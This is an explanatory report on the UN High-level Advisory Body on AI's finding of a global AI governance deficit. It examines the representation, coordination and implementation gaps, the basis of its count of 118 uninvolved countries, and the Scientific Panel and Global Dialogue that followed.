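# The UN AI Advisory Body's diagnosis of gaps in global AI governance

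## What did the UN Advisory Body find wrong with global AI governance?

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 39 experts, to advise on how countries should govern AI together. Governance here includes laws and treaties, as well as softer arrangements such as statements of principle, technical standards, summits and scientific assessments. The Advisory Body published an interim report in December 2023 and a final report in September 2024, both titled *Governing AI for Humanity*. In both, it found that the world has a "global governance deficit" on AI. The members argued that plenty of norms and institutions exist, but they form an incomplete patchwork, many countries have no part in them, and compliance is mostly voluntary.

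### From the 2020 Roadmap to the final report

Much of the diagnosis predates the Advisory Body. In the UN's 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, Guterres listed three problems that remained despite the many AI initiatives of the preceding years. Developing countries were largely absent from the prominent forums. No common platform brought the separate efforts together, although more than 160 sets of AI ethics and governance principles already existed. Public administrations needed more expertise to oversee the technology. Guterres proposed an advisory body to address these issues of "inclusion, coordination, and capacity-building", and the three gaps named in its final report four years later cover broadly the same issues.

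The Roadmap planned for a body made up of states, UN entities, companies, universities and civil society groups. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, the 39 members instead served in a personal capacity. They came from 33 countries and were chosen from over 2,000 nominations. They described their final report as a "majority consensus", meaning that they broadly agreed with it, but no member had to endorse every point and the report did not commit their employers.

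They wrote the interim report in under two months. The law professor David Kaye (2024), in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, identified a disparity of power as its founding assessment: a small number of actors hold economic, corporate and political power over AI, while the harms fall unevenly on everyone else. In many jurisdictions, the members had observed, AI governance can amount to developers and users policing themselves. Even if everyone involved acts in good faith, they added, such an arrangement encourages neither a long-term view of risk nor the involvement of a wider range of people. Most of their effort, however, went into describing what a working system would have to do, and the press release for the launch, the United Nations' *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023), presented a set of seven functions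 as the report's central piece. The Advisory Body arranged them by "institutional hardness", which Kaye took to mean a scale running from assessment and monitoring up to legal compliance:

1. scanning the horizon for risks and building scientific consensus;
2. making the rules of different jurisdictions interoperable and aligning them with international norms;
3. mediating between standards, safety frameworks and risk-management frameworks;
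4. easing the development and use of AI, for instance through liability rules and cross-border training and testing of models;
5. collaborating on data, computing power and talent in support of the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030;
6. monitoring and reporting on risks, with peer review and emergency response;
7. drawing up binding norms and holding actors to them.

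A list of necessary tasks does not show which ones are being neglected, or by whom. In the consultations that followed, participants asked for a more detailed survey of existing and emerging efforts and the gaps between them. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI held 18 thematic discussions with more than 500 experts, collected over 250 written submissions and polled 348 AI specialists in 68 countries about risks. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the report it then published, maps the initiatives, identifies gaps in representation, coordination and implementation, and makes seven recommendations for closing them.

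### The case for governing AI globally

The Advisory Body first explained why AI needs global governance, when most technologies get by with national regulation and some international standards. AI's raw materials, from critical minerals to training data, come from all over the world, and companies deploy general-purpose systems (those that users can apply to many different tasks) across borders. The Advisory Body expected the harms to cross borders too. It added that nobody understands the inner workings of current AI well enough to fully control its outputs, and that the people who decide to build or deploy it are not held accountable for using something they do not understand.

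National and regional rules stop at physical borders. A government can regulate an application on its own territory, but it has much less control over harmful applications that operate from abroad, or over the foreign data flows, computing infrastructure and energy sources that its own AI sector depends on. Leading AI companies can often influence downstream applications more directly than most countries acting alone, because they can reduce a risk in a model before others build on it.

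The Advisory Body's members believed that competition makes matters worse. Governments want the power and prosperity that AI promises, companies want the market, and without an inclusive global framework both may be tempted to cut corners. The Advisory Body called the need for global governance "irrefutable", but acknowledged that geopolitical rivalry was making cooperation difficult.

The Advisory Body wanted a global way to make the existing patchwork of AI governance coherent, with international law as its common base. It did not ask for global governance of every aspect of AI. It expected much of the work to happen at national and regional level, and it accepted that the UN need not perform every function itself.

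### The representation gap

The representation gap is the absence of many countries and communities from the forums that shape international AI governance. Most of these forums are plurilateral, meaning that a limited group of states runs them. Examples include the G7 group of large advanced economies and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries. The Advisory Body examined seven prominent non-UN initiatives of this kind and found that 118 of the UN's 193 member states, primarily in the global South, were party to none of them. Only a few instruments, all from the UN, counted as truly global: the 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024.

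The Advisory Body also found that national and regional efforts to build a common scientific understanding of AI leave many countries out. This can affect which questions an assessment covers, who funds it and how researchers carry it out.

The Advisory Body called it understandable for governance groups to limit their membership at an early stage, when governments are experimenting, competing over norms and not equally comfortable with a new technology. It argued that wider membership becomes more important as governance matures, and gave two reasons.

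One problem the Advisory Body identified is a lack of equity. People affected by a technology should have a meaningful role in deciding how to govern it, and many communities have historically had none. The launch announcement, the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024), says that a few multinational companies in a few countries develop AI, and that most people may have to live with the effects without any say in the decisions. The body's members thought the agendas of the major initiatives reflected this imbalance, with comparatively little attention to several subjects that matter to particular regions, such as training data, access to computing power, capacity-building, discrimination against marginalised groups and the use of AI in armed conflict. They also pointed to their own poll, in which respondents from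 the UN's Western European and Others Group perceived the risks differently from respondents elsewhere.

The other reason is that rules covering only part of the world may be ineffective, which matters even to someone unmoved by fairness. If some countries regulate and others do not, each has a reason to relax its requirements to keep or attract business, which the Advisory Body called a "race to the bottom" on safety and rights. The military equivalent is an arms race. Incidents can also start in one jurisdiction and do damage in another, so a response may depend on a government that had no part in making the rules. The members also thought it useful to hear from countries that disagree with one another, because a more varied group is more likely to anticipate threats and think of different ways to meet them.

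The Advisory Body set its most demanding conditions for red lines, meaning outright prohibitions comparable to the ban on human cloning. In a footnote, it maintained that such prohibitions will be enforceable only if the whole world accepts the norm and somebody monitors compliance. It noted that the cost of any given AI system falls over time, so more actors can afford it, but the cost of the most advanced systems, arguably the most important to control, has been rising. The Advisory Body held that global acceptance is necessary even though rising costs might seem to favour an agreement among the few countries able to pay them.

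They concluded from this that "selective plurilateralism" can undermine its own aims. Like-minded states that form a club to pursue compatible regulation, global safety and a shared view of the science cannot achieve these goals while most countries are absent from the meetings where members set agendas, exchange information and build relationships.

Countries beyond the original group can sign up to the OECD's AI principles, the G7's Hiroshima AI Process and the Council of Europe's convention on AI. The Advisory Body acknowledged this but doubted that enough countries would join fast enough to keep up with the spread of the technology. It took the two General Assembly resolutions as a sign that leading AI nations also saw a need for wider participation.

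### The coordination gap

Even if every country were represented in some initiative, the initiatives could still conflict. The coordination gap is the lack of any mechanism to make them work together. The Advisory Body found this gap both among initiatives outside the UN and among the UN's own agencies.

Outside the UN, governments and companies have adopted hundreds of AI guides, frameworks and principles, and dozens of forums discuss them. Adoption sped up sharply in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. A plurilateral agreement may not fit with the rules of a regional organisation, and the Advisory Body's members feared that the world could split into "disconnected and incompatible" regimes. No global mechanism connects all the bodies that write technical standards, all the international research initiatives, or all the programmes that train officials and engineers.

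The main international standards organisations have adopted many AI-related standards without a common vocabulary. By the Advisory Body's count, they had adopted 3 by 2018 and 117 by the middle of 2024. Words such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency" lack agreed definitions, so two standards can use the same term for different requirements. Some standards serve narrow technical purposes while others are meant to reflect ethical principles, and a user may not be able to tell how much meeting one standard implies about meeting another.

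No UN agency has a mandate for AI as a whole. Many agencies deal with it, but each approaches it from its own field and through its own contacts in national governments. UNESCO works with ministries of education, science and culture, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) with telecommunications ministries, and the International Labour Organization with labour ministries. Several governments had dealt with a similar problem at home by creating AI offices or AI safety institutes with responsibilities across sectors.

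To show how the UN's work had developed, the Advisory Body drew on a survey for the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024). UN organisations coordinate their work through the Board. An inter-agency group sent a questionnaire to 57 UN entities and received 45 responses (the Advisory Body reports 44). The respondents identified over 50 relevant instruments. The Advisory Body sorted the documents it selected by whether each concerns AI specifically and whether it is legally binding.

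| Type of document | Number | Binding | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments in other fields that may apply to AI | 27 | 23 | Convention on the Rights of the Child; Chicago Convention on civil aviation; Berne Convention on copyright |
| Documents specifically about AI | 29 | 0 | UNESCO's ethics recommendation; World Health Organization guidance on AI in health; UNICEF guidance on AI for children |

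The binding instruments come from other fields, so someone must first work out how they apply to AI, such as what a labour convention requires of an employer that uses it. The documents that address AI directly are not legally binding. The totals are only a rough measure of activity because neither list is exhaustive and the entries vary greatly in weight. In the white paper's annex, for example, more than 100 approved ITU standards share a single entry, while individual treaties and reports have their own.

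The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination regarded these instruments as a strong foundation and recommended presenting them to governments as a combined toolbox, though it also wanted better coordination. The Advisory Body agreed that the volume of work showed the UN was responding, but judged the response ad hoc, developed in separate fields without an overarching strategy. It expected more overlaps as more agencies came under pressure to act. But it thought that, with "proper orchestration", the same efforts could provide an efficient route to inclusive governance in areas such as health and education.

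### The implementation gap

The implementation gap has the shortest analysis of the three gaps, at four paragraphs and a box on funding. The term covers anything missing that is needed to turn a commitment into a result, and the Advisory Body used it for two rather different shortages.

The first is a lack of accountability. Governments and companies have made many promises about AI, but there is little follow-up to check whether they keep them. The Advisory Body suggested peer pressure and mutual learning among states, and engagement with business modelled on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which set out what companies should do to prevent and redress abuses. Civil society and scientists would hold both governments and companies to account. These remedies are mild, and some participants in the consultations had asked for a new institution with "muscle and teeth".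 But the Advisory Body also reported feedback that monitoring and enforcement would first require treaty obligations, and that nobody had yet made the case for institutions to do this for AI as a technology.

The other shortage is capacity. A country without trained people, computing power and data cannot make much use of AI or supervise it well, whatever agreements its government has signed. According to the final report, none of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country. The members treated this as a proxy, because most such clusters have few of the specialised chips that advanced AI needs. They also cited an analysis of grants from mainly American foundations between 2018 and 2023, in which only 10 per cent of grants for AI projects serving the Sustainable Development Goals went to organisations in low- or middle-income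 countries. Many governments had adopted national strategies to build up infrastructure and talent, and a few international assistance programmes were emerging, but the members considered these efforts poorly connected and underfunded.

No global fund had the scale and mandate to make up the difference. The Advisory Body estimated the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, but it called this range indicative and did not publish a calculation. The sum includes in-kind contributions from companies, such as computing time, and would support talent, computing power, training data, model development and collaboration on applications. Even $1 billion is less than 1 per cent of estimated private investment in AI in 2023.

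The members compared this with money already available for digital development. The UN's Joint SDG Fund, which supports work on all the Sustainable Development Goals, received about $57.7 million in 2023, and its stream for digital transformation had financed one project, worth $250,000. The fund cannot pay national governments directly or support projects that cross borders. The World Bank's Digital Development Partnership had invested $10.7 billion in more than 80 countries by the end of 2022, but it focuses on broadband, digital public infrastructure and data.

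## What does the figure of 118 countries measure?

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI explained how it had arrived at the figure of 118 in the notes around a single chart. The seven initiatives in its sample were:

- the OECD's AI Principles (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20, a group of large advanced and emerging economies (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
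- the Ministerial Declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a forum for putting principles of responsible AI into practice (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI summit, in the United Kingdom (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration, from the second summit (2024)

The Advisory Body counted a country as a party if it had endorsed the relevant intergovernmental document. Six of the seven items are non-binding principles, declarations or statements, and the other is a drafting group, so "party" here does not mean party to a treaty. The Advisory Body left out the UN's own instruments and any initiative confined to one region. It also did not count a country as involved just because it belonged to the European Union or the African Union.

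Under these rules, 75 countries were party to at least one initiative and 118 to none.

| Initiatives to which a country was party | Number of countries |
|---|---|
| 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 23 |
| 1 | 21 |
| 0 | 118 |

The seven countries in the top row are the G7 members: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The 118 countries make up 61 per cent of the UN's membership, and their share varies widely between its five regional groups.

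| Regional group | Member states | Party to none | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Western Europe and Others | 29 | 0 | 0% |

The chart gives regional totals but doesn't name the 118 countries. The membership and signatory lists of the seven initiatives point to a set of countries that fits the total for every region. For example, the six African states that took part are Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa.

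### How the rules shape the result

Only G7 members could endorse the G7 statement, so including it meant that at most seven countries could be party to all seven initiatives. Without it, nine countries would be party to all six remaining initiatives. The two additional countries are apparently Australia and Türkiye. The figure of 118 would stay the same, because every G7 member is party to at least one other initiative in the sample.

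The Council of Europe's drafting group makes much more difference. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 European member states, so one could easily have classed its convention as regional. The Advisory Body counted the drafting group as interregional, presumably because governments from other continents also took part. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven non-member states negotiated the treaty. Five were Latin American, and none came from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia.

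According to the membership lists, 16 states count as party to anything in the sample only through this drafting group. One is Uruguay, and the others are European states outside the OECD, such as Albania, Georgia and San Marino. Without it, the number of countries party to nothing would rise from 118 to 134. In the Eastern European group the number would rise from 1 of 23 to 11 of 23, and in the Western group from none to four very small states. Europe's near-complete coverage therefore depends heavily on one item in the sample. But the African figure would still be 48 of 54, so the gap between the regions would narrow without disappearing.

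The rule about regional organisations, by contrast, raises the figure. All 48 uninvolved African states belong to the African Union, so counting membership of it as involvement would reduce the figure from 118 to 70. Doing the same for the European Union would not change the total, since all its members are already party to at least one of the initiatives themselves. There is a fair case for the Advisory Body's rule, because an African Union official's presence at a meeting does not allow each of 54 governments to negotiate.

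The exclusion of UN instruments affects the figure most. Almost every UN member belongs to UNESCO, so counting its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI would remove nearly all of the 118 countries from the group. Counting the General Assembly's first AI resolution, adopted unanimously in March 2024, would leave none. The 118 countries are absent from a selection of prominent forums outside the UN, but they may still take part in other international agreements on AI. The figure is still relevant to whether those forums can substitute for a global process, though it cannot show whether a global process would work better.

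UN communications have since repeated the number without these qualifications. In *UN moves to close dangerous void in AI governance*, a UN News article about a General Assembly meeting on AI in September 2025, Lennon wrote that 118 countries were not parties to "any of the significant" international initiatives of recent years. The article omits the sample, the definition of a party, and the fact that the count covered only non-UN initiatives. It also quotes the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, who said that all 193 member states would have a seat at the table "for the first time". The Advisory Body had been more careful and named the UN instruments that were exceptions to its finding.

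### Updating the count to 2026

The Advisory Body expected its survey of governance arrangements to be out of date within months. Two later summits in the series that began at Bletchley, held in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, produced declarations similar to those in the sample. Many published counts of the signatories mix states with organisations, so the two need to be separated.

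The law firm RPC's guide *AI Regulation Globally* (2026) gives the number of countries that signed in Paris as 60. The signatory list from the AI Action Summit (2025) has 60 entries, but only 57 are UN member states. The other three are the Vatican, the European Union and the African Union Commission. An apparently earlier list, attached to a copy of the summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), counts Estonia twice and does not yet include Cambodia.

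The New Delhi Declaration gained endorsers after the summit. India's IT minister announced 86 countries and two international organisations, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined. That brings the number of states to 89. A list from the AI Impact Summit (2026) includes Bangladesh but not the other two, and identifies the organisations as the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. By June, RPC put the total at 92 countries and organisations without naming the new endorser, so the number of states may now be 90.

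Only 75 countries were party to any initiative in the Advisory Body's original sample, so counting a new declaration signed by *n* states would lower the figure of 118 by at least *n* − 75. For the New Delhi declaration, the minimum reduction is 14. The Paris declaration has fewer than 75 state signatories, so the calculation does not guarantee any reduction.

The real numbers are higher, because each text lacked signatures from some of the original 75. Comparing the lists gives five newcomers in Paris: Cambodia, Djibouti, Kazakhstan, Morocco and Thailand. New Delhi had 29, among them Bangladesh, Cuba, Ethiopia, Iran, Tanzania and Uzbekistan. Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Türkiye were among the earlier participants that did not endorse the New Delhi declaration. Three countries were newcomers on both lists, so the two summits brought in 31 of the 118.

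If the Advisory Body had added these two declarations to its sample, making nine, and applied its own rules, about 87 countries would have been party to none of them. That is 45 per cent of UN members, down from 61 per cent. The share of countries party to none would have been 72 per cent in Africa, 54 per cent in Asia and the Pacific, and 55 per cent in Latin America and the Caribbean. Africa would have gained the least in proportion, although the African Union Commission signed in Paris.

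This improvement has limited significance because the New Delhi text is non-binding. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the summit as stronger on investment than on binding commitments. In much of the declaration, governments take note of voluntary platforms, principles and guidance. A government gives up very little by endorsing it, which probably helps explain why so many did. But most of the original sample was non-binding too, so this is no reason to leave New Delhi out of an updated count.

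The count would also change if it covered Chinese-led initiatives. China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, during the period the sample covers. According to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), around 40 states, mainly from the global South, took part through workshops, but there is no official public list. Representatives of about 100 states took part in an associated group on AI capacity-building. By the same subtraction, at least 25 or so of these states must be among the 118. However, attending a meeting is a looser connection than endorsing a text, and nobody can add either group to the count properly without a list.

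The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025) rates the preparedness of 40 countries on six pillars, one of which is international participation. Six of the 40 had signed all five declarations that the index considered, according to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). That is 15 per cent, compared with the fewer than 4 per cent of UN members that were party to all seven of the Advisory Body's initiatives. The index covers different documents and only about a fifth of the UN's membership, so it cannot be used to check the figure of 118. It does suggest that signing every document is unusual even among the countries that researchers choose to study.

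### Does the count overlook participation?

In *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly*, a Brookings Institution commentary on a leaked draft of the report, Kerry (2024) considered the figure thin support for the claim of a governance deficit. Kerry thought it made sense that the G7 had taken the lead, because AI has advanced the most in its member countries, which gives them the greatest need to act and the resources to do so. Kerry also argued that small groups of like-minded countries had moved faster and achieved more concrete results than a body of 193 members with very different interests could.

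The Advisory Body acknowledged that the existing initiatives had produced "meaningful gains" and accepted selective membership at an early stage, so it disagrees with Kerry mainly about how long that stage should last. Kerry's explanation fits some G7 members better than others. As Schwab and colleagues note, most of the leading general-purpose models are built in the United States and China, and China is not in the G7.

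Kerry also objected that the count misses several ways other countries take part. The G7 invites leaders from the African Union and elsewhere to its summits. Kerry wrote that all UN member states took part in adopting the UNESCO recommendation. A 53-country Friends Group supports the G7's Hiroshima Process, which produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Kerry listed 19 countries from the global South that belong to this group, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that took part in the Bletchley summit.

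The list changes the figure of 118 only slightly, because the Advisory Body had already counted most of these countries as participants. According to the membership lists, 16 of Kerry's 19 countries are among the 75 participants, and only Brunei, Laos and Thailand would be new. The full Friends Group may include a few others. The New Delhi summit brought in 29 newcomers, which is some evidence against the Advisory Body's doubt that voluntary sign-ups would spread fast enough. Even so, about 87 countries remain outside the enlarged sample almost two years after the Advisory Body published its report.

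The objection is more persuasive when it concerns what the number leaves out. The sample omits the Commonwealth Artificial Intelligence Consortium, for instance, even though the consortium spans several regions and sits outside the UN. It has worked on skills, data and policy since 2023. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) names Rwanda as its leader and lists eleven other countries that champion it, including Fiji, Togo, and Trinidad and Tobago. Ten of these twelve countries are among the 118.

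The count excludes regional work by design. Okolo and Raji describe an African Union AI strategy from July 2024 and a declaration, adopted at a summit in Rwanda in April 2025, that 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed. They also identify 13 African countries that had national AI strategies or draft policies as of July 2025. Eight of these, including Ethiopia, Ghana and Tunisia, were not party to anything in the Advisory Body's sample.

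A database of AI policies also suggests growing activity. The Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025) recorded 734 policy instruments from 78 countries and regional organisations. The global South produced 20 per cent of those introduced in 2017 and 38 per cent of those introduced in 2024. These are mostly domestic programmes, recommendations and strategies, so they do not contradict the finding about international forums, but they mean that the 118 is not a list of countries with no AI policy.

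### Does signing show influence?

The Advisory Body's underlying concern was who shapes the rules, and endorsements are only a rough guide to that, as the record of the leading AI powers shows fairly clearly. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts that China signed the Bletchley Declaration, declined to sign at Seoul and signed again in Paris. The United States and the United Kingdom signed at Bletchley and Seoul but not in Paris. All three endorsed the New Delhi text. Their choices presumably reflect what they thought of each document, since all three had access to the meetings.

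On the membership lists, China was party to two of the seven initiatives, the same number as Rwanda, but few people would conclude that the two have equal influence over AI governance. The count also gives every state the same weight whatever its population, as is normal at the UN. The 118 countries make up 61 per cent of governments but have well under half of the world's people, because the 75 participating countries include India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria.

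If countries can endorse an agreement without having much influence over it, the figure of 118 understates how many are left out. Okolo and Raji argue that countries of the Global Majority, their term for marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania, should help to originate agreements. They do not count attending on the sidelines, or signing a text that others have drafted, as meaningful inclusion. By this standard, some of the 75 were barely involved either, and a long list of late endorsers in New Delhi would do little to close the gap.

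The Council of Europe's treaty is the only case in the sample where the Advisory Body counted participation in drafting. The treaty opened for signature only in September 2024, the month of the final report, so there were hardly any signatures to count. Participation in drafting is arguably a better measure of influence than endorsement, and the two measures give different results. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay all helped negotiate the text, but Okolo and Raji found that no Global Majority country had signed it by July 2025. According to Schwab and colleagues, Cameroon and Ghana joined the committee responsible for the treaty as observers in 2025, after the negotiations had ended.

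## How did the diagnosis lead to new UN bodies, and are they closing the gaps?

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI made seven recommendations in its final report. UN member states have so far created two of the institutions it proposed, a scientific panel and a regular meeting on AI governance. Both give countries outside the main forums a much larger part in the discussion. The evidence on coordination is early and mixed, and neither body has many ways to close the implementation gap.

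### What the Advisory Body proposed

| Recommendation | Main task | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| International scientific panel | Assess AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks every year | Representation, coordination |
| Policy dialogue | Bring governments together twice a year to compare approaches | Representation, coordination |
| Standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and standards, and find missing ones | Coordination |
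| Capacity development network | Link centres that offer training, computing power and data | Coordination, implementation |
| Global fund | Help countries that cannot otherwise obtain these resources | Coordination, implementation |
| Global data framework | Agree principles and model contracts for training data | Coordination, implementation |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Support the other six and connect UN agencies | Coordination |

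When the Advisory Body discussed the panel, dialogue, network and fund, it named the gaps each was meant to address. The entries for the other three are inferences from their tasks.

The panel is meant to help governments, which know less about AI than the companies that build it. Much fundamental research has moved into those companies because computing power is expensive, and the Advisory Body reported concerns that financial interests may steer this research. Its members also thought that the volume of claims about AI makes it hard to separate hype from reality, which favours large companies over policymakers and the public. The panel's independent experts would review existing research and give every government the same assessment, so countries would not each have to repeat the work. Experts from all regions would help choose the questions.

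The members drew on the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports they credited with making cooperation easier and moving climate negotiations towards concrete policies. But they advised against directly copying any existing panel. They wanted annual reports on AI, quarterly digests on its uses for development, and extra reports whenever new risks or serious gaps in governance emerged.

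The Advisory Body intended the policy dialogue for countries that do not already agree. Its members expected regular meetings to build relationships that governments could use in a crisis, and perhaps to lead to new norms over time. Governments could also work on making the rules of the G7, the OECD and regional organisations more compatible. The AI summits had offered less continuity. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul one six months later, while Mexico and New Zealand endorsed only the Seoul one.

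The other five proposals were more practical. The standards exchange would help the organisations that write standards to agree on terms, rather than write standards itself. The capacity network would ideally have at least one or two centres in each region, sharing computing power that might otherwise lie idle. The fund would not guarantee anyone access to the most advanced computing resources, but the members suggested that a fairly modest sum could pay for training smaller models, such as one that teaches farmers in their own language. The data framework need not be binding. The AI office would cost less than a separate secretariat for each new body.

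### Why it did not propose an agency

None of the seven institutions would have had the power to inspect or penalise anyone. The Advisory Body's terms of reference included considering a new international agency for AI, but its members did not recommend one for the time being. They had received feedback that treaty obligations would have to come first, and had found little interest among governments in an expensive new organisation. They also wanted proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year.

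The best-known model, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), did not fit AI very well either. The IAEA rests on a bargain in which countries share the peaceful benefits of nuclear energy and guarantee that they will not turn it into weapons. Nuclear energy involves specific materials and well-defined processes, and states control much of the infrastructure, whereas AI has an extremely wide range of uses and its most powerful capabilities are spread across companies and countries. The Advisory Body also expected AI weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, to be inexpensive to build and easy to hide.

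However, another of the Advisory Body's examples suggests that a treaty may not have to come first. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force without a treaty in 1989 to combat money laundering. Its members review one another's compliance, and countries that ignore its recommendations damage their reputations. The Advisory Body called this a useful template for AI, but none of its seven recommendations includes comparable peer review.

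The members accepted that a light approach had risks. AI systems are so fast and opaque that a response may come too late if governments wait for a threat to appear. They listed developments that could justify an agency:

- the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state
- signs of "superintelligence"

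In the meantime, the scientific panel could commission research on whether such a point was approaching, and governments could use the dialogue to share information about serious AI incidents.

### What member states adopted

In September 2024, the same month the final report was published, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they decided to establish the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. They did not create any of the other five institutions. Negotiations over the details ended on 26 August 2025, when states adopted the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. This resolution broadly follows the Advisory Body's design but is more modest in several respects.

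| | Advisory Body's proposal | 2025 resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Panel members | 30–50 | 40, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation |
| Panel's initial term | 3–5 years | 3 years |
| Panel's publications | Annual report, quarterly digests, ad hoc reports | Annual report, with thematic briefs if the Panel wants them |
| Frequency of the dialogue | Twice a year | Once a year, for up to two days |
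| AI incidents | Governments share information voluntarily | Not mentioned |
| Support | New AI office | Existing UN staff and resources |
| Military AI | Possible topic for the dialogue | Excluded |

The military exclusion leaves out a subject that the Advisory Body had said existing forums neglect. The Body wanted the AI office to focus on civilian uses, but it also suggested that the UN's disarmament office contribute to the dialogue on military systems.

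Leaving out incidents also weakens the Advisory Body's answer to the risk of acting too late. The Panel can still write a brief on whether the world needs a stronger institution, and governments can still raise incidents when they discuss AI safety, but the resolution does not assign either task to anyone.

### The Scientific Panel

The resolution required the Secretary-General to hold an open call for candidates and recommend 40 of them to the General Assembly. This time, member states voted before appointing them. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the selection covered 140 countries and the members come from all five UN regions. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. They are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

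The Panel first met in March 2026 and published its first assessment on 1 July. Its members completed the assessment in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth in AI's capabilities. It adds that governments need evidence to govern AI well, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear.

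Some of the Panel's findings bear directly on the Advisory Body's diagnosis. As Tanner and colleagues summarise them, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, leaving roughly 10 per cent for all other countries. The Panel traced the divide between countries to differences in their capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as in their access to it. It also found that AI agents' capacity to carry out software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind.

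Any government can now consult an assessment that experts from every region helped to write. The Panel has published the full report in English and French, and the executive summary in the UN's six official languages. The imbalance between companies and states is harder to correct, because the Panel's mandate is to analyse existing research and the resolution gives it no right to demand information from companies. In a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, participants complained that outsiders still have limited insight into how leading AI companies manage risks internally.

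The Panel's distance from governments is more disputed. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, examined it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Governments help set the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers. This slows the work, and a full assessment takes six to seven years. In the negotiations over the AI Panel, developing countries wanted a limited channel for administrative guidance and a larger role in nominating experts. Countries of the global North opposed any channel through which governments might influence the Panel.

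As a result, the Panel can report every year, but its drafts get less scrutiny and governments have less of a stake in the conclusions. Oweke also questioned its independence from industry, since four of the 40 members hold their main jobs at large US technology companies. The resolution did not settle how the Panel should make its rules of procedure, because governments could not agree on detailed principles. The Panel therefore improves the representation of experts from different regions more than that of their governments.

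### The Global Dialogue

Governments' main opportunity to take part is the Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. All 193 member states were invited but not all attended, although Tanner and colleagues describe them all as sitting at the same table.

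Even the lower figure, 163 delegations, is a large change from the 75 participating countries the Advisory Body had counted. If all 163 came from UN member states, at least 88 of the 118 countries it had counted as absent sent one. That is about three times as many of them as endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Attendance is a weak commitment, but the Advisory Body's complaint was that these countries were missing from the discussions.

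Some evidence also suggests that they influenced the agenda. Six months of consultations drew over 1,500 written submissions, and the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* notes that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. One of the four themes in Geneva was closing the divides in capacity and access, which the Advisory Body had considered neglected elsewhere. The ambassadors of Estonia and of El Salvador, one of the 118, chaired the meeting.

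The United States, which has most of the computing power, took part at working level, through a senior adviser from the White House science office. Universal membership does not guarantee that the country will engage much.

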